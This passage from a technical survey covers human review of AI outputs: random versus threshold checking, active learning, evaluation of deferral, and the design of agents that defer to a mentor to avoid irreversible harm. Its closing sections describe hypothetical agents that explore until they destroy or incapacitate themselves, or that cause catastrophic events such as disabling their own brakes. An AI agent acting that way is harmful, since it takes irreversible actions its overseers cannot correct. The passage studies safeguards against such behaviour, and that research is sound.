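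When f(x) is a calibrated chance of error p, the best q(x) is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A medium-risk case in the running example is ten times as likely to be wrong as a low-risk one, but it should get only about three times the chance of review. In practice, nobody knows the true size of the prediction's errors. For questions with two possible answers, Zrnic and Candès use the score 2·min(p, 1 − p), which is proportional to p when p is below one half. They mix this rule with uniform random sampling so that no case has a chance of review near zero.

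The table applies these rules to the running example, with 500 reviews a day and predictions that are correct for each group. Where the score would give high-risk cases a chance of review above 100%, the table caps it at 100% and spreads the rest of the budget over the other groups.

| Rule | Chance of review: low, medium, high risk | Standard deviation of the estimated error rate | Errors caught per day |
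|---|---|---|---|
| Flat random | 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.61 points | 11.5 |
| Proportional to the chance of error | 2.2%, 22%, 100% | 0.65 points | 72 |
| Half of each | 3.6%, 14%, 53% | 0.54 points | 42 |
| Best for estimation | 4.1%, 12%, 21% | 0.53 points | 25 |
| Threshold with random tie-breaking | 0%, 44%, 100% | No unbiased estimate | 90 |

Asking in proportion to the chance of error is slightly worse for estimation than ignoring the scores, because it leaves too few reviews for the 9,000 low-risk cases. An equal mixture of the two rules is almost as good as the best possible rule. But the best rule for estimation catches only 25 errors a day, compared with 90 for the threshold, so the operator can't both catch the most errors and get the best estimate from the same 500 reviews.

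Zrnic and Candès measured how many fewer labels their method needed on three datasets. They compared it with a classical estimate, which averages a random sample of labels and ignores predictions, and with uniform random sampling that uses the same predictions.

| Quantity to estimate | Labels saved against the classical estimate | Labels saved against flat sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
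| Approval of Biden's and Trump's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% and over 70% | About 25% |
| Relation between age and income in census data | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Relation between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | About 20–25% |

In the survey and protein data, most of the saving in labels came from using predictions, and choosing which cases to label added a smaller gain. When the model had learned from only ten survey responses, choosing cases by its uncertainty did worse than sampling every case with equal probability, until the researchers let the model learn from the new answers.

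Later work tries to guard against such bad scores. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, start with an uncertainty-based rule and move it toward flat sampling while keeping the budget fixed. They estimate the size of the model's errors from earlier answers and choose the mixture with the lowest variance, allowing for some mistakes in those estimates. If they find the best mixture accurately, the result in large samples is no worse than either pure rule. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead fit a flexible curve from uncertainty to the chance of asking. When they used it to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40, each chest X-ray label was worth up to nearly three labels from flat sampling.

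However, flat sampling is hard to beat by much. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the election survey experiment with cases arriving one at a time. Flat sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mixture, and results on three other datasets were similar. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that no rule was best on every dataset and that flat sampling was competitive.

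In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) let the system pick its next request from all the remaining cases instead of deciding on each in turn. Each remaining case's chance of being picked is at least a fixed fraction of its chance under flat sampling. This method usually beat the sequential one on eight datasets, but simpler methods sometimes did better. An operator who has not checked the scores therefore has good reason to start with flat sampling.

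### Measuring what deferral achieves

The error rate does not measure how much the humans improve on the AI. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment and compare each case's outcome with what would have happened otherwise. This is easy if the system records the AI's answer even when it defers. For each deferred case with a known true answer, the effect of deferring is +1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the AI was right, and 0 otherwise.

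The average effect on deferred cases is larger than the change in overall accuracy, because the other cases are unaffected. In the running example, reviews raise accuracy by 0.9 points overall but by 18 points on the 500 deferred cases. On a hate speech dataset, Palomba and colleagues found an effect of about 2 points when humans took every case and about 30 when they took only the tenth that the system most preferred to defer. On galaxy images, deferral reduced accuracy at many thresholds. On chest X-rays, it helped significantly for male but not female patients.

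These comparisons need a true answer from a source other than the reviewer. If the operator treats the reviewer's answer as the truth, the reviewer always counts as correct, so deferral can never appear to do harm.

Sometimes the AI's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, for example because a company won't share them with an outside auditor. The analyst then has only human answers on one side of the threshold and only AI answers on the other. Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, which compares accuracy just above the threshold with accuracy just below it. The method assumes that human accuracy and AI accuracy would each change smoothly with the score, so any jump at the threshold comes from the switch between them. An analyst can sometimes disprove this assumption but can never verify it.

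The result applies only near the threshold. If the system defers cases with an estimated chance of error above 10%, the jump shows whether review helps cases at about 10%, which helps in deciding whether to move the threshold slightly. It doesn't show whether review helps cases at 1%. Even near the threshold, the estimates can be inconclusive. In synthetic data, Palomba and colleagues found clear effects that matched the threshold that gave the best accuracy, but most estimates on real datasets were not statistically different from zero, partly because the test sets were small.

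Recording both answers to deferred cases does not show how review would affect the remaining cases, since no human has answered them. Requesting human answers to a random sample of those cases would show this. Palomba and colleagues call random abstention impractical for deferring systems. That is a fair objection to letting an AI decide randomly chosen hard cases so that evaluators can see how it does, but a weaker objection to randomly reviewing confident cases, which takes only the reviewers' time. For hard cases, *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* suggests that regulators could require vendors to show evaluators the model's hidden answer in some minimum fraction of abstentions.

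### Learning a rule from the answers it collects

If a system updates its rule from human answers, its current rule determines which answers it can learn from. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study insurers, who can establish fraud only in claims they investigate and usually investigate those with the highest predicted chance of fraud. They prove that an insurer can update its model with the ordinary formulas, as if it had chosen claims at random, if the choice depends only on past data. But always investigating the top-scoring claims gives the model too little variety. In simulations, this strategy could fail to find the true pattern of fraud, while drawing claims with probability proportional to predicted fraud appeared to find it. The researchers offer a conjecture about when a strategy succeeds but do not fully prove it.

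A deterministic rule can avoid this trap if it allows for its own uncertainty. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues study a language model that can defer queries to a queue of experts. The system generates 20 answers to each query and uses the share that agree as its confidence. It receives the correct answer only if it defers, and only after an expert reaches the query.

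KL-PBD calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible for each confidence level, given the expert answers so far. It defers a query to the expert if, at that accuracy, the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from using the expert's time and delaying later queries. A level with few answers has a very low plausible accuracy, so the system keeps asking about it until the evidence improves. The extra loss from not knowing the accuracies in advance grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of queries, and only logarithmically if no level is too close to the point where asking and not asking have equal expected loss.

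The experiments show why this caution matters. On medical exam questions, the model Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. Over 100,000 queries, KL-PBD's total loss exceeded that of the best policy with full knowledge by the equivalent of 100 wrong answers. The excess was 2,579 for a rule that treated the agreement rate as the true accuracy. It was 2,237 for a greedy version that used the average accuracy so far, because a few lucky early answers could make it stop asking about a level for good. On one set of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, treating it as the true accuracy led to a smaller excess than KL-PBD (232 against 424).

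KL-PBD shows that a system can learn from its own requests without randomizing them, but the analysis assumes that each level's accuracy never changes. Suppose a review in the running example costs a tenth as much as an error, there is no queue, and the system plans for 100,000 cases. If about 1% of the low-risk answers are wrong, KL-PBD stops asking about that group after roughly 200 reviews. If the group's error rate later rose to 20%, the system would not detect the change because it would no longer receive reviews for that group.

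### Can an operator see confident cases without randomizing?

An operator could review every case on certain days. Each such day takes 10,000 reviews, as many as flat random checks at 5% use in 20 days. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this gives the exact error rate for that day without weights. But if the error rate triples for a week between two full reviews, the operator would miss it, while flat random checks would probably show it on the first day.

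Reviewing every twentieth case is a deterministic rule that also spreads the work out. It works about as well as a random draw unless the order of the cases has a pattern, such as batches of 20 forms that always start with the same type. Choosing the starting point at random gives every case a 5% chance of review, but it makes the rule randomized.

Changing the threshold temporarily reveals part of what a fixed threshold hides. Lowering it for a week sends reviewers the next most doubtful cases and gives analysts a second cutoff at which to use regression discontinuity. But the operator can reach the cases where the AI is most confident only by lowering the threshold until humans review everything. Differences between weeks may also reflect other changes, such as a new type of customer.

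In the system of Saketos and colleagues, the rule changes with the length of the experts' queue, so it may treat two queries at the same confidence level differently. If queue length is unrelated to how hard a query is, this works much like a random draw. However, it affects only confidence levels near the cutoff.

The best alternative to random checks is an outcome that becomes known whether or not anyone reviews the case. A program that predicts delivery times receives the actual time for every parcel, usually within days, so random checks would add little. Other outcomes become known late or only for some cases. A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it lends the money. Complaints are incomplete too, because a customer may complain if the AI wrongly refuses a refund but probably won't if it grants an undeserved one.

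## Which rule learns more from the same number of human answers?

When a system sees outcomes only by asking a human, the answers also serve as its training data. Neither kind of rule always helps it learn more from the same number of answers. With a deterministic rule, the system can learn from very few answers if the labels follow a pattern that its model can represent. Randomized rules work under weaker assumptions and help avoid redundant requests when the system has to choose many cases at once. A model with many features and few answers often learns most from cases chosen uniformly at random.

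### The selective-sampling perceptron

The perceptron is a simple algorithm that learns to sort cases into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It multiplies each feature of a message by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means spam and a negative one means legitimate mail. The size of the total, ignoring its sign, is called the margin and is used as a measure of confidence. In the ordinary version, the perceptron receives the correct label after every message. If its prediction was wrong, it adds the message's features to its weights when the message was spam and subtracts them when it was legitimate.

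Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, adapted this method to streams in which the system has to request each label. For every message, the system takes three steps:

1. It computes the total p and predicts the label from its sign.
2. It asks a human with probability b/(b + |p|), where b is a positive number that the operator chooses.
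3. If it asked and its prediction was wrong, it corrects its weights. Otherwise it leaves them as they are.

With b = 1, the chance of asking falls from 91% at a margin of 0.1 to 20% at a margin of 4 and 1% at a margin of 99, but it never reaches zero.

Suppose the filter misclassifies a daily newsletter with a margin of 4, and each correction moves the total by 1. With b = 1, it first asks about the newsletter on its fifth mistake, on average. The margin then falls to 3, and the next correction takes four more mistakes on average. The filter gets the newsletter right after about 15 mistakes. A threshold rule that asks only at margins below 1 would never ask about the newsletter, so it would keep making the same mistake unless answers about other messages happened to correct it.

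The guarantee for this algorithm covers any sequence of messages and labels, as long as no label depends on the random draw for its own message. Let u be any fixed set of weights, γ any positive margin and X the length of the longest feature vector. Let H be the total amount by which u falls short of the margin γ on messages where the system asks and is wrong. Then

E[mistakes] ≤ (1 + X²/(2b))·E[H]/γ + ‖u‖²(2b + X²)²/(8bγ²).

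The left side includes mistakes on messages that no human saw. If some u of length 1 classifies every message correctly with a margin of at least γ, then H is zero. Setting b to X²/2 then simplifies the bound to X²/γ², the classic bound for a perceptron that receives every label. With X = 1 and γ = 0.1, the expected number of mistakes is at most 100, however long the stream is. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the system ask less often and raises the bound to about 303.

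The proof relies on the formula for the chance of asking, b/(b + |p|). When H is zero, each mistake that the system corrects uses up b + |p| of a fixed total, so each mistake it makes uses up b on average, however confident the system was. This is because the system rarely asks about its confident mistakes but makes more progress when it corrects one.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of requests. If most messages have margins near zero, the system asks about nearly all of them. But in experiments on real text, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that their selective algorithms tended to do as well as versions that received every label, while using substantially fewer labels.

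### Asking within a confidence width

A deterministic rule can limit the number of requests under favorable assumptions about the labels. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a rule that asks when the model's margin is smaller than its possible error. This approach draws on earlier margin-based work, including a 2012 paper by Dekel and colleagues.

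With two labels, the model gives each case x a score f(x) between −1 and 1 and predicts the label from its sign. The system then considers all other models of the same type that nearly match f on the cases it has already asked about. It finds the largest difference Δ(x) between any of their scores for the new case and f(x). It asks exactly when

|f(x)| ≤ Δ(x).

Suppose the score is 0.3 and the width Δ is 0.4. The true score could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, so either label could be more likely, and the system asks. After more answers, the width might shrink to 0.2. The true score must then lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so the system can predict the more likely label without asking.

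If one of the models is the true one, it almost certainly stays within this width. The system therefore makes avoidable errors only on cases where it asks, since it has to predict before it receives the answer. For T cases, let T_ε be the number on which even the true model has a margin of at most ε. Let R measure how hard it is to fit the scores, and let D be the eluder dimension, which measures how many cases in a row can each reveal something new. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for every ε:

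- the number of errors beyond those of the true model is at most εT_ε + R/ε
- the number of requests is at most T_ε + RD/ε².

For a linear model with d features, R is about d log T and D is about d. If the true model's margin is always above ε, the rule therefore makes on the order of d/ε excess errors and d²/ε² requests. Both grow only logarithmically with the number of cases.

*Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, by Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, also studies labels from a noisy linear source. It shows that a selective learner's error can fall faster per label than that of a learner that asks about everything. This advantage becomes exponential when no cases lie near the boundary.

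The perceptron's guarantee holds for any labels, but these results depend on an assumption about how the labels are generated. Sekhari and colleagues let the cases come in any order, even one that an opponent picks, but they assume each label is a random draw with probabilities given by a fixed model from the class the system is fitting. If a company changes its refund policy after the width has shrunk, the system may keep applying the old policy without asking. KL-PBD, the deterministic deferral rule of Saketos and colleagues, has the same weakness.

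Some problems need many requests even when the labels are well behaved. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models, where T is the number of cases, in which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T requests will make at least √T excess errors on some problem. With a million cases, that threshold is about 1,000 requests.

They also cover reviewers who say only whether the system's answer was right. The rule for when to ask is still deterministic, since the system asks whenever more than one label remains plausible. But the system now picks its answer at random from the plausible labels, because a reviewer who rejects one of several labels does not reveal which of the others is correct.

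### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, assume that the cases and their labels are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but not that any model in the class is right. When every model is imperfect, a system that asks only about borderline cases can settle permanently on one that isn't the best in the class.

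Suppose a mail filter can learn only a cut-off for the number of links in a message:

| Links in message | Share of mail | True label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | Legitimate |
| One | 5% | Spam |
| Two | 2% | Legitimate |
| Three or more | 48% | Spam |

The best filter treats any message with a link as spam and is wrong on 2% of mail. A filter that starts by treating only messages with three or more links as spam is wrong on 5%. If it asks only about messages with two or three links, the ones nearest its cut-off, every answer confirms its prediction.

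Adding some random requests may not be enough if the filter counts all answers equally. Suppose it always asks about messages with two or three links and has a 10% chance of asking about any other message. In 10,000 messages, it receives 200 answers about two-link messages and about 50 about one-link messages. The cut-off at three links still looks better, with about 50 errors against 200. Inverse-probability weighting counts each one-link answer ten times, because the filter had a 10% chance of asking for it. The 50 errors become 500, and the filter switches to the better cut-off.

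Beygelzimer and colleagues combine these weights with a rule for setting the probabilities. The system starts with a list of candidate models and a loss that runs from 0 to 1. For each new case, it finds the largest difference in loss that any two remaining candidates could have, and it asks with that probability. For example, if the losses of the candidates range from 0.2 to 0.5 when the true label is spam, and the range is narrower when it is legitimate, the system asks with a 30% chance. After t cases, it drops every candidate whose weighted average loss exceeds the lowest one by more than

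Δₜ = √((8/t)·ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidates at the start and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best candidate is never dropped, and the expected loss of the final model is within about 2Δₜ of the best. Because t counts every case, including those without labels, the model is nearly as good as if humans had labeled them all.

This rule is only partly random, and it becomes deterministic when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The losses of any two candidates then differ by either 0 or 1, so the system asks exactly when at least two candidates disagree. It also needs no minimum ask probability in this case, because an answer cannot change the ranking of candidates that all give the same prediction. An overseer who wants to estimate the error rate still needs a minimum, since all the candidates could be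 wrong together.

How many answers this saves depends on how good the best model is. On problems where good candidates rarely disagree, if the best model's loss is L, the system requests at most a constant multiple of LT + √T answers over T cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is unavoidable. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that getting within ε of the best error rate η can require on the order of dη²/ε² answers under any rule, where d measures the complexity of the model class. Ordinary learning can require on the order of dη/ε². So on the hardest problems, if the best model is wrong on 10% of cases, no rule for choosing cases can reduce the number of answers by much more than a factor of ten.

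In an experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the system asked for less than a third of 2,000 labels and did about as well as a learner that received all of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested a simpler version on five standard datasets. It trains ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and asks more often when the trees disagree, but always has at least a 10% chance of asking.

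| Dataset | Share of labels used | Error with those labels | Error with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| spambase (spam) | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| pima (diabetes) | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| letter (printed letters) | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| yeast (proteins) | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

These results show that a system can skip many labels and lose little accuracy. But the baseline learner received every label, rather than the same number as the system for randomly chosen cases. A random 40% of the labels in the adult dataset might also have given an error rate close to 14.5%. The apparent improvement on pima amounts to about seven cases in a test set of 230.

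### Can randomizing save requests exponentially?

The guarantees so far compare particular rules. It would matter more if some randomized rule needed far fewer requests than every possible deterministic one. Two papers from September 2026 prove that a randomized rule can need fewer requests than any deterministic rule, exponentially fewer in one paper and slightly fewer in the other.

The exponential result in *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026) concerns queries to an optimization routine, not questions to people. The problem has T items in an unknown order, with positive labels up to some point in that order and negative labels after it. The learner predicts the labels one at a time and sees each true label afterwards without a query. It can also give the routine a set of labeled items, and the routine returns a labeling of all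 T items that fits them.

Li studies a routine that always returns the fitting labeling with the fewest positives. For every deterministic learner, there is an order of T items on which its mistakes and calls to the routine add up to at least T − 1. A randomized learner that Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami published in 2025 makes only on the order of log T mistakes and log T calls on average. For a million items, T − 1 is about a million, while log₂ T is about 20. The deterministic total is so high because an opponent can work out the learner's next call in advance and order the items so that each call settles the position of at most one item and every prediction about an unsettled item is wrong.

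The gap depends on which labeling the routine returns. If it returns the middle one of those that fit, a deterministic learner needs at most 20 calls and makes at most 20 mistakes for a million items. If it returns only whether any labeling fits, randomized and deterministic learners both need a number of calls proportional to T to keep their mistakes to about log T. Li's theorem therefore gives no direct reason to randomize requests to a human, who labels one case at a time.

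*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) studies requests for the labels of individual cases. In one example, the learner has to find the only positive case among m cases. A deterministic learner may need m − 1 requests. A learner that asks about m − 2 randomly chosen cases fails only if the positive case is one of the two it left out, which has probability 2/m. With 100 cases, randomizing saves one request out of 99 and adds a 2% chance of failure. Wang and Dughmi leave open whether randomizing can ever make learning from labels exponentially faster.

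### Choosing many cases at once

Randomizing has a more practical use when humans label cases in batches. The operator in the running example might send 500 cases to reviewers every evening and retrain the model the next morning. The obvious deterministic method is top-K selection, which takes the K cases with the highest scores. But it scores each case without considering the others in the batch. If the 100 most uncertain forms all have the same unfamiliar layout, the model may learn most of what it could from all 100 answers from the first one alone.

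*Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly scores go out of date. The experiment started with a digit-recognition model that had 20 labels and 73% accuracy, then added labels one at a time. The score was BALD, which estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. After about 50 more labels, the ranking of the top 1% of cases was negatively correlated with the original ranking. The cases that were most informative at first tended to become the least informative, because the model had since learned from similar ones.

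Their remedy is to add random noise to the scores before taking the top K. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, this is the same as drawing K cases one after another, without replacement, using known probabilities. They tried three versions:

| Where the noise goes | Chance of being drawn is proportional to |
|---|---|
| The score s | exp(βs) |
| The logarithm of the score | s^β |
| The logarithm of the rank r | r^(−β) |

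The number β controls how closely the draw follows the scores. At β = 0 every case has the same chance of being drawn, and as β grows the method approaches top-K selection. In the second version, a case with a score of 0.6 is twice as likely to be drawn first as a case with a score of 0.3 when β = 1, and 256 times as likely when β = 8.

Kirsch and colleagues compared these methods with top-K selection and with two methods designed to avoid redundancy, BADGE and BatchBALD:

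- On a dataset with four slightly altered copies of each handwritten digit, all three randomized versions clearly beat top-K selection in batches of 10. They also beat BADGE and came close to BatchBALD.
- On traffic camera images, in batches of 100, the second version did about as well as BADGE. Both were slightly better than top-K selection and much better than uniform random choice.
- On data about infant health, where the aim was to estimate the effects of a treatment, the second version beat both top-K selection and uniform choice over 400 trials.
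- On artificial images with one underrepresented group, the second version was slightly more accurate than top-K selection and had a smaller accuracy gap between groups. With a misleading link between color and label, it made no significant difference.

The results on traffic and artificial images come from only three trials each, so the small differences there are weak evidence.

Randomizing improves these batches by making them more varied. A system can also get variety by calculating how much the cases in a batch overlap, as BatchBALD does, but this takes much longer. Choosing 500 cases out of 10,000 took about 30,000 seconds with BatchBALD, or more than eight hours, and 409 seconds with BADGE. The randomized method took 0.2 seconds, as did top-K selection.

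It also matters less as the model improves. Kirsch and colleagues froze the scores at two points in training and kept choosing cases by them. With scores from the 20-label model, accuracy fell behind after about 20 more labels. With scores from a 120-label model that was 93% accurate, the next 50 labels were as useful as if the system had updated the scores every time. An operator could therefore use small batches at first and larger ones later.

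The training method also affects how much a model learns from the same answers. Standard training treats the labeled cases as independent, even though earlier answers influenced which cases the system chose later. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training objective for the probability that the system would choose each batch, given the answers it already had. When the system chose cases by uncertainty, this raised average accuracy after the first 100 labels by 6% with one case per batch, 8.6% with five and 10.5% with ten. In a small demonstration with 140 chosen labels, standard training reached 92% accuracy and the corrected version reached 99.5%, the same as a model trained on all 700 labels.

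Inverse-probability weights are an older way to correct for how cases were chosen, but Kalkanli and colleagues cite earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues in which these weights made neural networks perform worse. Weights that give an unbiased estimate of the error rate do not necessarily produce the best model.

### When uniform random choice wins

All the methods above assume that uncertain cases are worth more than random ones. This can be false even if the uncertainty scores are perfect. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, study logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They prove that choosing the cases nearest the boundary between the classes gives a worse model than uniform choice if three conditions hold:

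- The model has far more features than labels.
- Only a small share of the labels come from an initial random sample.
- Many unlabeled cases lie close to the boundary.

The result holds even if the labels contain no errors and the system knows the true boundary when it chooses cases.

To see why, suppose that one feature determines the label and 999 others are irrelevant. With only 100 labeled cases, the irrelevant features will happen to differ between the two classes, and the model will give them some weight. The total weight on the irrelevant features, relative to the weight on the useful one, is roughly

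√((d − 1)/n) ÷ (average distance of the labeled cases from the boundary),

where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. Here the square root is about 3.2. If random cases lie 3 units from the boundary on average, the ratio is about 1. If the most uncertain cases lie 0.3 units away, it is about 10, and the irrelevant features dominate the model's predictions. Borderline cases show precisely where the boundary is along the useful feature, but the model first has to find out which feature is useful, and clear cases are better for that.

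Țifrea and colleagues tested this on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features each, from areas including finance, ecology and chemistry. They started with labels for six randomly chosen cases and tried labeling budgets of up to about a quarter of the number of features. On most datasets, choosing cases uniformly at random was more likely to give the better model over a wide range of these budgets. On 9 of the 15, the largest gains from choosing uncertain cases were typically smaller than the largest losses. With larger budgets, choosing uncertain cases eventually gave better models.

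Choosing some cases at random and the rest by uncertainty did not solve the problem, since choosing every case uniformly at random still performed better for a large share of the label budgets. Removing the quarter or half of the cases closest to the decision boundary of a model trained on all the data helped a great deal, but an operator with few labels has no such model. Avoiding the cases closest to the current model's boundary did not help.

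Neural networks show a similar pattern. Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024), in *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, compared seven popular methods with random choice on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They started with 10 labels, added 10 at a time and repeated the experiment five times. Below 500 labels, almost none of the methods beat random choice, and below 100 none did reliably. The seven included methods that favor varied cases as well as methods that favor uncertain ones, so adding variety does not fully solve the problem.

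The paper's own method chooses the cases with the largest predicted reduction in the model's overall error. It outperformed the other methods on seven benchmarks, so uniform choice is a strong baseline but not the best method, even when few labels are available.

Operators can easily have too few labels. Suppose the operator in the running example trains a small classifier on 4,096 features from a large neural network. At 500 answers a day, it takes more than eight days for the answers to outnumber the features. Many of those features probably overlap, so uncertainty-based choice might start to help sooner, but choosing uniformly at first is safer.

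An operator can also use the first answers to decide when to switch. With 2,000 uniformly chosen answers, for example, the operator can hide the labels of the first 1,000, let an uncertainty-based rule pick 400 of those cases, and train one model on them and another on 400 picked at random from the same 1,000. The other 1,000 answers then serve as a fair test of both models. Answers from a threshold rule do not allow this comparison, because they include no cases from below the threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the answers their method collects can also help to test other versions of it, because the method records the chance of each request.

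## How should an agent ask when a mistake cannot be undone?

If a single mistake can do permanent harm, an agent should not leave it to chance whether it asks in time. Most agents with formal safety guarantees have a fixed trigger that calls a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar or every option could end badly. They also ask at random, mainly to learn what the mentor would do.

### Why acting is harder than labeling

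An agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, unlike a spam filter's wrong guess, which does not change which message arrives next. Suppose a robot learns to drive from recordings of a person who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the robot drifts toward the edge, it reaches positions the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a bound by Ross and Bagnell on how such mistakes add up. If an imitator errs at rate ε in the situations that the human meets, its expected errors over T actions can reach T²ε rather than Tε. Each action has a chance ε of leading the imitator into a situation the human doesn't meet, where it can get up to T later actions wrong. With 100 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 errors instead of 0.1.

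Some mistakes also rule out any recovery. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions, one leading permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. The agent has no information about which is which, so it cannot guarantee a good result by experimenting.

Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or start again. Without that assumption, thorough exploration is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible behavior in any environment. To do so, they must keep trying everything, so they eventually cause every conceivable event or lose the ability to cause it. If that event is the agent's own destruction,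 it ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

A mentor can explore in the agent's place. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent asks once, sees which action the mentor takes and never has to try the other one. The mentor needs to know one safe action but not every dangerous one.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. It selects models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, then picks the plan for which that reward is highest.

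Suppose β is 95% and three models have probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%. The agent considers only the first two.

| Plan | Value under the 70% model | Value under the 27% model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shortcut | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Usual route | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shortcut has the higher average, but the agent prefers the usual route. Such an agent would rarely discover anything by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. To decide when, it takes these steps:

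1. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. It calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
3. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and defers if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number.

If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the chance of deferring is half the average of max(0, X − Y). Y is 0.5 in the example above, so if 30% of the draws give the mentor a value of 0.9 and the rest give it no more than 0.5, the agent defers with probability 0.3 × 0.4/2, or 6%. The chance grows with both how much more the mentor could earn and how likely that is.

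The agent also always defers, with no randomness, when Y is zero, meaning that every plan might earn nothing under some plausible model. Real rewards in this setup are always above some positive minimum, so the agent almost surely meets this condition only a finite number of times.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They give no rate for either result. A falling chance also doesn't imply a finite number of requests. If the chance were 1/t at step t, the expected number of requests would grow without limit, though very slowly.

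The proof about performance depends on the random draw. Suppose the mentor keeps having a clear advantage under some model that never becomes implausible. Each time, the agent has at least a fixed chance of drawing that model together with a small Z, which makes it defer. It therefore has a positive chance of deferring for k steps in a row, for any k. Over unlimited time, it sees enough of these stretches to predict correctly where the mentor's behavior leads. Any remaining advantage must then come from rewards more than k steps away. But the agent discounts distant rewards, so for a large enough k the remaining advantage is smaller than the one assumed, which is a contradiction. An agent that asked only when the mentor's average advantage passed a fixed value could stop asking without ever testing an advantage that was real but that it considered unlikely.

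The safety proof does not use the draw. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its own brakes, imagine a world identical to the real one except that all rewards stop once the event occurs. Experience cannot rule this world out before the event. If β is high enough, the agent always takes it into account, so any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either prefers another action or, if every plan scores zero, defers. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

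(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the initial probability of the altered world divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β above 99.999%.

This protects people only if the mentor would not cause the event either. The agent is also far too slow to build except with very simple models.

### A fixed safety trigger with random exploration

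Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify this design and separate its two reasons for asking. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor in two cases:

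- whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or less
- at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a stretch of ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards.

The threshold alone provides the safety guarantee. If L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent never causes an event before a mentor does. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant. Over its whole lifetime, the agent makes at most L·ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) safety requests in expectation, where w is again the initial probability of the true environment. Each additional bit in K doubles the required L, which doubles this limit.

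The random stretches let the agent match its best mentor. They take up on the order of T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps, so their share eventually approaches zero, but this can take a very long time. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. After a million steps, it has a 1% chance per step of starting a random stretch, and each stretch lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. That share is about 26% after a billion steps and about 4% after a trillion.

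No computer can run this agent exactly. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid a useful discovery that no mentor has made.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

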